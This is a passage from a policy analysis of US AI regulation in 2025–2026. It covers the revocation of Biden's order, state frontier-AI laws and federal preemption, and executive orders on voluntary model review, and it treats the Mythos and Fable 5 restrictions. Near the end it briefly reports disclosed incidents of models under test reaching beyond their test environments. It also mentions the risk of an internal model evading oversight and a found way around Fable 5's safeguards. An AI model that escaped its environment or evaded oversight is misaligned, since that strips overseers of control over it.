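The race argument explains very little of the revocation. Trump would very likely have revoked Biden's AI order even if DeepSeek had never existed. He had promised to do so, he canceled 77 other Biden measures with it, and the reasons he gave were largely about Biden's social and regulatory policies. His complaint about "engineered social agendas" was probably aimed at the order's principle on equity and civil rights, one of its eight principles.

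Supporters could reply that nobody should expect a careful rationale in a list of 78 revocations, and that "dominance" meant dominance over China from the start. Trump's advisers may have been thinking that, but it doesn't explain how the reports would have let China catch up. Even Sacks's post only asserted that the reports held American companies back.

The administration added a demand on frontier AI developers over ideological bias. The plan called for the government to contract only with developers who ensure that their models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". On the day of its release, Trump also signed an order on the "truthfulness and ideological neutrality" of models that the government uses, VOV World reported. A developer can avoid this demand by not selling to the government, so it isn't a binding rule like SB 53. But a company that wants the contracts has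 to spend time defining neutrality and testing for it. If every burden on American developers helps China, this one does too, and the plan doesn't account for that.

Chip policy is harder to interpret. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department scrapped Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have required licenses for advanced chip exports worldwide. It called the rule burdensome and turned to measures aimed more narrowly at China, according to Kharon. Some people in the administration wanted the longest possible technical lead, which is a reason to favor worldwide licensing, since smugglers can route chips through other countries. Others wanted the world to run on American technology, and worldwide licensing gets in the way of sales. When the administration withdrew another draft rule on chip exports in March 2026, a former official told Freifeld of Reuters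 that the decision probably reflected internal differences over how to achieve AI supremacy.

The race with China explains much of the plan outside the section on red tape. Faster construction, exports to allies and tighter chip enforcement all make sense as ways to stay ahead. But dislike of regulation and of Biden's social aims would have been enough to produce the policy on AI rules, and the race made that policy easier to defend.

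### What ended and what carried on

At first it was unclear what the revocation had stopped. Agencies and companies had already begun many of the actions in Biden's order, and the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review) that it did not know which of these actions should stop. Roll Call (2025) reported that companies outside frontier AI, in health care and recruitment, were unsure about the rules while they waited for the new plan.

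Little changed in practice for frontier AI developers. They had answered the Commerce Department's survey a year earlier, and the rule requiring quarterly updates was not yet in force. They no longer had a continuing duty to report or faced the prospect of a stricter one.

| Subject | Under Biden's order | In the July 2025 plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety tests | Developers had to report red-team results | CAISI tests models in partnership with developers |
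| Security of model weights | Developers had to report their precautions | Agencies help developers protect their technology |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report location and capacity | No duty to report |
| Foreigners training large models on US cloud services | Commerce had to propose a rule making cloud companies report them | No duty to report, but stricter enforcement of chip export controls |

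In the inequality from the first section, the relative delay (d) and the security loss prevented (R) were probably both close to zero. The reports took staff time but did not delay any release, and those provisions gave officials no power to do anything about a model if its report alarmed them. It is therefore hard to believe that the order seriously held back American AI or that it had been protecting the public from a catastrophe.

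The government lost information when Trump revoked Biden's order, and some of it concerned China. The order had a provision for finding out how well each developer guarded its models' weights, which matters in a race because a spy who copies a model's weights wipes out the lead in that model overnight. Another provision dealt with whether foreign companies were training large models on American machines. Someone who took the race seriously could have kept those two provisions and dropped the rest.

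Testing under voluntary agreements continued. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before release, and in September 2025 both companies described continuing work with CAISI. The revocation did not cancel these agreements because they were separate from the reporting duties. But a developer could withdraw from its agreement, and a developer that had never signed one had no federal duty to let CAISI test its models.

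## How has it been used against state AI laws?

When Trump revoked Biden's order, frontier AI developers were left with no general federal duty to report on safety, and states acted to fill the gap. California's governor signed a law on frontier developers in September 2025, and New York's signed one that December. The federal government has tried several times since May 2025 to stop state AI laws, starting before either of these was signed. Supporters of most of these attempts have complained that following fifty different laws is expensive and that regulation will make America lose the race with China.

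### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is mostly about disclosure. Its best-known duties are publishing a risk framework and reporting incidents, and it also protects whistleblowers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold have fewer duties. With each new model, they must publish information that includes its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

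New York's RAISE Act started out tougher. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model in the state if it posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026. The two laws still differ in that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

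Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead deals with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job, insurance or a place at a school. It covers businesses that use such systems as well as developers, and its duties depend on what a system does, not on how much computing power was used to train it. A small company selling software to screen job applicants could fall under Colorado's law while being far below the thresholds in SB 53.

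| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Colorado (2024 act) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main concern | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination |
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems |
| Main duties | Publish a risk framework, report incidents | Publish a risk framework, report incidents | Documentation, bias assessments, reasonable care |
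| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Not an incident-reporting law of this kind |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | June 2026, until legislators voted to replace it |

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act with stated reservations about its effect on innovation and competition, and five other leading Democrats in the state later pressed the legislature to delay it, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026).

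### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed specifically at AI. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened to it. Charlie Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI, so he does not defend state power for its own sake.

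The budget bill was a convenient place for the moratorium because the Senate can pass budget measures by a simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation. An ordinary bill would have needed votes from seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster.

The China argument for the moratorium was the same general one that Cruz and OpenAI were making that spring. But some Republicans defended the moratorium for a reason unrelated to China. They did not want a few large Democratic states, such as California and New York, to decide AI policy for the whole country.

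The moratorium's supporters softened it as it moved through Congress. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five, and exempted "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology. They also made it a condition of new federal broadband money, so a state could in principle turn down the money and keep its laws. The Senate still voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium.

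That margin overstates the opposition to preemption itself. Bullock found in November that many Republicans and one or two influential Democrats still wanted Congress to override state AI laws. But more and more politicians had rejected doing so without putting anything in their place.

The moratorium was also far too broad for the race argument to justify. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states had banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required disclosure of it, and 16 had set up bodies to study AI. It is hard to see how any of these laws could delay OpenAI by even a week. A supporter who cared only about the lead over China could have asked Congress to block just the laws on frontier model development.

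Congressional Republicans tried again on November 20, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Congress treats the bill as must-pass, so a clause that would fail on its own has a better chance inside it. The race argument also suited a defense bill because it presented state AI laws as a national security problem. The sponsors had not published their text when Bullock wrote a few days later, so outsiders could not check which laws it would block or what, if anything, would replace them. The attempt failed, and three weeks after it began, Trump acted without Congress.

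### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11. According to the Associated Press's summary in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), he reasoned that letting states complicate the rules for an industry spending trillions of dollars was too risky in the race with China.

In the order, Trump made three complaints about state laws. He said they create a patchwork of 50 regimes, which is hardest on start-ups. He also said that some force developers to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders. The complaint about start-ups is weak against SB 53, whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, but more plausible against Colorado's act.

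An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits and money. He told the new litigation task force to challenge state laws that interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish its list of onerous laws, which had to include at least those that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure test could be used against SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

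The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The administration had cut the program's construction costs, leaving about $21 billion of its $42.45 billion unspent. States on the Commerce Department's list were to lose their share of this remainder "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants, including a binding promise not to enforce the state's AI law while it received the money. Six months earlier, the Senate had struck out a moratorium tied to broadband funds, and Trump was trying to get a similar result without Congress.

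Section 8 of the order lists exceptions, but they apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. They cover child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure, state governments' own purchases and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". Section 8 does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one, though the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

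### Fifty laws, or any law at all

Trump wrote that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, and that the country needs one national standard instead of 50. These two arguments call for different policies.

The patchwork argument is about duplication. Suppose that complying with one state's law on frontier models delays developers by *c* weeks, and that each further law, because it differs a little, adds *x* weeks. With *n* such laws, the total delay is *c* + (*n* − 1)*x*. One federal standard with the same duties would reduce this to *c*, and removing every rule would reduce it to zero. To justify removing every rule, a supporter has to show that *c* itself is too long a delay, which the patchwork argument doesn't do.

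With invented numbers, let *c* be 2 weeks and *x* half a week. If all 50 states wrote their own frontier laws, the delay would be 26.5 weeks, and a single standard would save developers nearly six months. With three such laws, the delay would be 3 weeks, and a single standard would save one week. The saving therefore depends heavily on how many states regulate frontier development. By June 2026, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois had passed laws of this kind. States have passed well over a hundred AI laws, but most don't belong in this calculation.

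A federal standard could slow developers more than the patchwork does. If Congress added duties that raised *c* to 4 weeks, developers would lose a week more than they would under the three state laws. The extra safety might be worth the delay, but speeding up American AI could not be a reason to adopt such a standard.

Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that conflicting state rules on model development were plausible but had not yet appeared. That conclusion needs some updating now that California's SB 53 is law, though the patchwork is mild so far. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. New York's amendments also moved its law toward California's.

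Supporters of preemption have a stronger argument based on the market for frontier models. These models are much the same in every state, and they cost a great deal to develop but relatively little to supply to one more customer, so uniform rules make more sense for them than for, say, the use of AI in schools. California's law also affects how companies build models for people in Texas, who can't vote for California's legislators.

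When Congress overrides state rules, it usually writes a federal rule to replace them, as it did with food labels. In the late 1980s, manufacturers faced a growing number of state labeling bills, complained of a patchwork, and asked Congress for one national rule. Congress gave them one, but it was strict, and it let the states enforce it.

Bullock accepts that preempting state laws without replacing them with federal rules can be wise, and cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as a precedent. The act stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and also cut federal regulation of them, because Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better than state or federal regulators would.

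He argues that the AI moratorium was different because it was so broad. By 1978, Congress had decades of experience with airline regulation, and it blocked state rules on only a few well-understood subjects. States could still license pilots, zone the land around airports and hold airlines liable for damaged luggage. A law blocking all state rules on "airplanes" would have been unthinkable.

Congress could use the race argument to justify a considered decision that no government should require, for example, published risk frameworks. But most supporters of the moratorium didn't ask for that. They said a federal framework would come later, which concedes that some binding rules are compatible with winning the race. Bullock objects that a moratorium makes a federal framework less likely, because a company already protected from state laws has little reason to bargain for a federal one.

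Supporters reasonably answer that early rules on a new technology can be hard to remove even after they turn out badly, and that a polarized Congress may be too slow to deal with bad state laws one at a time. Bullock grants part of this, but he also judged that the state AI laws in effect in late 2025 placed no significant burden on developers. If he was right, waiting to see which laws caused trouble would have done little harm.

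### What the agencies did

The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, its conditions for the broadband money and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were all due on March 11, 2026, but none had appeared by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The list was supposed to guide the task force's lawsuits. The campaign was meant to reduce regulatory confusion, but it was also causing some, since S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) described companies as unsure which laws they would have to follow.

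The broadband threat had still not been carried out in the fall. In early September the department set aside some of the $21 billion for a new round of construction bids. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* reported that later guidance would have to specify which states could not have the rest because of their AI laws. At the end of the month, states were still waiting to hear how they could use the money, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

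The FTC produced a proposal, with comments due by July 31. The FTC (2026) argued that a law like Colorado's is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. This theory matters less for frontier developers because it concerns laws that make companies change their models' outputs, which a duty to report safety incidents does not do.

States did not seem deterred. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans introduced some of them. Illinois legislators passed a bill almost unanimously that went beyond California's by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that people in Illinois are "pretty independent."

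The administration may have had more success in private. Axios reported that the White House had intervened in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. When legislators quietly drop a bill, no lawsuit follows, so the order may have deterred more legislation than is publicly known.

### Colorado in court

The administration first went to court against state AI regulation in April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit against Colorado on the side of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI had sued two weeks earlier, on April 9, arguing, among other things, that an AI model is a protected form of expression.

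Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, said that success in "the AI race" depends on removing barriers to innovation and adoption, and that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". He did not explain how a law about bias in loans and hiring would help China. It arguably could under Sacks's definition of victory, in which the winner is the country whose technology the most people use, because businesses might adopt AI more slowly if they feared lawsuits. The law has much less to do with who trains the best model.

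The legal claim has nothing to do with China either, so a judge could decide the case without forming a view on the AI race with China. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department says Colorado violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate on the basis of characteristics such as race and sex, and by letting them discriminate to promote diversity.

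On April 27, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put xAI's case against the state's 2024 AI act on hold without deciding it. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had asked for the delay because the legislature might change the law before it took effect. Colorado could not penalize violations that occurred before the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. xAI did not have to file the request until 28 days after the state adopted final rules under the 2024 act or any law that amended or replaced it. By May 9, both chambers of the legislature had passed a bill to repeal the act and replace it with a narrower law on automated decisions, according to the news site AlgeriaTech.

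The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but it can take only part of the credit. Polis had been pushing for changes since he signed the act, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025, before Trump issued his order. Much of the restraint on state AI laws has come from state politicians. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill resembling Colorado's, Texas legislators narrowed another bill, and Hochul had New York's bill rewritten. The Associated Press attributes the vetoes and retreats to governors who thought such measures too onerous for the industry's development. A governor can reach that view out of concern for jobs and investment, without accepting the China race argument.

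### Two attempts at a federal standard

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that Trump had ordered. It asked Congress to override state laws that conflict with the administration's approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Trump had written in December 2025 that a carefully crafted national framework could ensure that the United States wins the AI race. The document was only four pages long, and Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Congress had not enacted it by December 2026.

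On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the blocked provisions would include a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks in AI-made content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", in the words of Trahan's office, and state attorneys general would enforce the federal version.

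The bill would require more of large developers than SB 53 does. They would have to publish similar frameworks, covering catastrophic risks, the security of their model weights and the danger that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. They would also face regular outside audits, which SB 53 does not require, and penalties of up to $1 million per day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

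Both sponsors appealed to competition. Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States in the lead, and Trahan said it would let the country set the global standard without "smothering American innovation". They evidently think a developer can undergo audits and still win. The draft is therefore good evidence that people who want America to stay ahead can accept the patchwork argument while rejecting the argument against all binding rules.

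Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk, but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

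Bullock similarly argues that the laws Congress blocks should cover the same subjects that Congress regulates. The draft meets this test fairly well on frontier safety, where it would replace state duties with stricter federal ones. It does worse if it blocks state laws on development without replacing them. The three-year limit helps because Congress would have to revisit the issue. But Bullock had warned that even three years may be too long for AI, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

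Key members of both parties criticized the draft within days.

### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. A moratorium on state AI laws like the one proposed in 2025 now looks very unlikely. But Trump could still veto a strict federal law, so the easiest outcome is for Congress to pass nothing, which would leave the state laws in force.

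Some House proposals from November would set federal rules and leave stronger state laws in place. Carson wanted this kind of floor, and it addresses the fear that Congress will use a weak national law to cancel better state ones. It does little for developers who object to duplicate rules, because New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois could keep its auditors. Congress can offer developers full uniformity only by barring states from going further, and the states' defenders will want strong federal duties in exchange.

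Preemption might also give developers less relief than they hope for. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it had broken laws against unfair and deceptive business practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Those laws apply to every company, so the suits could probably have gone ahead under either the final version of the moratorium, which would have spared generally applicable laws, or the Great American AI Act, which targets laws specifically about AI development. A month later California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

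## What happened when AI models themselves became a security worry?

In April 2026, federal officials came to fear an American AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It could find and exploit software flaws so well that Anthropic kept it from the public. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected organizations, including large technology companies and banks, so that they could repair their own systems first. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon summoned Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

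Under the race argument, a stronger American model is a gain for national security. Mythos was such a model, but a longer lead over China would not keep criminals or spies from getting it.

At first the White House responded piecemeal. It stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first to beat China. Then Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was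 not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

### The order Trump would not sign

By mid-May officials had drafted an executive order. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, describe a leaked copy in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Most of it told federal agencies to strengthen their computer networks. The disputed part let a developer ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", a category that the National Security Agency (NSA) would define with classified tests of hacking ability. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. No developer had to take part, and one clause ruled out mandatory licensing.

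Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on the afternoon of May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the country was "leading China" and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". He added that the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

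Accounts conflict over why Trump decided not to sign the order. Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, called Trump that morning. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order, and Kahn writes that he had attended briefings on it that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Semafor's sources named all three men too, and said they had succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk and Meta denied this, saying that Musk and Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after he decided not to sign, according to an AFP story in The Standard. Some of Nextgov's sources said instead that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

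The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the government most wanted to see, backed the order, though technology companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14. Trump's supporters were divided too. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president had urged him to make the government test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, polled Republican voters and found that 79% favored such tests.

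Sacks objected that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice, slow releases and give China the lead. He also worried that a later administration could make it compulsory. His prediction about government is reasonable, since an agency with staff, tests and a list of covered models already has most of what a licensing office needs. He had said on his podcast that "AI ideologues or doomers" wanted to use Mythos to build something permanent in Washington.

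The argument about China is weak against this particular draft, because a developer that feared losing ground could have declined the review. Sacks also said that government approvals would solve a problem that didn't exist, because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. That is true only while every developer with a model like Mythos chooses to hold it back.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that 90 days was a real drawback, because a company that took part would release its model later than one that stayed out. They also called it an open question whether the government's testers could keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. But the competitor that gains from a delay is as likely to be in California as in China. A voluntary review delays only the companies that cooperate, whereas a binding rule would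 delay all American developers alike.

### What he signed twelve days later

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful and that it couldn't put off an order forever. Trump approved a new version on the night of June 1, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, and signed it the next day.

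Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by crediting America's lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", a sentence carried over from the draft. The one important change from the draft was to the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the framework voluntary, and says he and a White House economic official pushed for the clause against licensing. Sacks may have secured the voluntary framework and the anti-licensing clause earlier, because Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found both in the May draft.

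The revision is hard to reconcile with a general objection to testing. If voluntary review would have endangered the lead in May, a shorter one should also have endangered it in June, though less. Trump evidently thought some delay was acceptable but 90 days was too much, which is the kind of judgment the inequality in the first section requires. Nobody in the administration published an estimate of how much either period would reduce the lead.

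The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The public could wait longer than 30 days if those partners get the model first. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The tests concern only hacking, so the order creates no review of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the main concerns of Biden's order. Biden had required developers to report their test results, whereas Trump asked them to share the models themselves voluntarily.

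Other parts of the order are about defense. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate how they find software flaws and release fixes. Officials also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Signing the order also allowed Bessent to explore a similar framework with China, a person familiar with the matter told WIRED. Those talks had been on hold until the administration settled its own policy. A matching Chinese review would reduce the delay for American developers relative to Chinese ones, so the cancellation in May had postponed a possible answer to the concern Trump cited for it.

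### What a voluntary framework can secure

A willing developer can give the government several weeks to find out what a model can do, warn the owners of vulnerable systems and get repairs under way, without a new law from Congress. The order also provides for confidentiality and trade secret protection, which makes it easier for a company to agree.

But officials can't use the framework to make a developer submit a model, or to hold back a model that does badly in the tests. In late June, Meta had still not signed up and the White House was publicly urging it to, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Six weeks later, Meta was among the companies that agreed to the finished framework at a White House meeting, Fortune (2026) reported. Public pressure can therefore partly substitute for a legal duty, at least for a large company with a lot to lose from a quarrel with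 the president.

That is roughly what the order's critics on the right expected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications". Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Both complaints can be right, because a company may find it hard to refuse while the public still has no assurance that anyone has tested a given model.

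The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, developers would limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. These limits could hurt a developer more than a late release would, if its researchers would otherwise have used the new model in their own work.

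The framework leaves out open models. This suits people who want American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones, but it is an odd choice for a security review. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a company can withdraw a closed model if a danger turns up later but can't recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in September that the framework also lacks a way for companies to report publicly on incidents that their advanced models cause before release. That gap had become obvious after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Keeping some test results secret is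 sensible when they could guide an attacker, but secrecy about who is covered and what the procedure is does less for security and makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the framework works.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Late on Friday afternoon, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

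Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, which made the letter a binding rule. Twenty-two days after Trump shelved an optional review to protect the lead over China, his administration cited China among its reasons for a rule that took one of America's most capable models off the market.

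The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the withdrawal kept nothing of value from China and prevented almost no harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed a letter supporting its position, but the government did not publish its own evidence, so outsiders could not compare it with Anthropic's.

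Anthropic had also done the voluntary testing that the new order asked of developers. A person close to the company told Reuters that it had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before release and had received approval to deploy it. This did not protect the company three days later.

The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. But the department had long told companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or code behind it, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The firm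 also found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to require a license for every foreign person worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He lifted the rest on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. That threat makes them much closer to legal duties than anything in the June 2 order, though they apply to only one company.

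Supporters of the race argument can defend the letter without contradicting themselves. A testing requirement slows American developers, while an export control keeps their technology from rivals, which someone who wants a long lead should generally favor. But the letter cut off far more people than rivals. In Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, complained that it cut off Canadians while loopholes still let advanced chips reach China. It also cut off Americans, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else.

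### OpenAI's turn, and the quarrel with the Pentagon

In late June the government intervened with OpenAI too, asking it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that officials had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials were responding to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities and had not suddenly become stricter.

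OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement voluntary. It sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people defending computer systems and everyone else. The general release came in July.

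The OpenAI case weakens but doesn't remove the suspicion that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic. The administration and Anthropic had fallen out earlier in the year over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a form of national security blacklisting. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) dates the label to February, and Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) dates it to March. They were still in a legal fight when Anthropic announced Mythos. Kahn adds that in May officials had looked much less closely at OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos. In June Anthropic received a letter threatening prosecution, while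 OpenAI received a request.

The limits at issue in the Pentagon dispute were Anthropic's own, not a rule for AI developers. The Pentagon's defenders can argue that elected officials should decide which lawful uses the military may make of a tool, and that an army can't depend on a supplier with a veto. Even so, the label further burdened one of the few American companies at the frontier.

### From the accord to December

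On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on frontier models. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. They should also make sure their models don't break into other systems. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments.

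The accord goes further on paper than SB 53 because it includes outside audits, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. This concession is notable because a company that expected such audits to make America lose its lead would be unlikely to agree that they might one day be compulsory.

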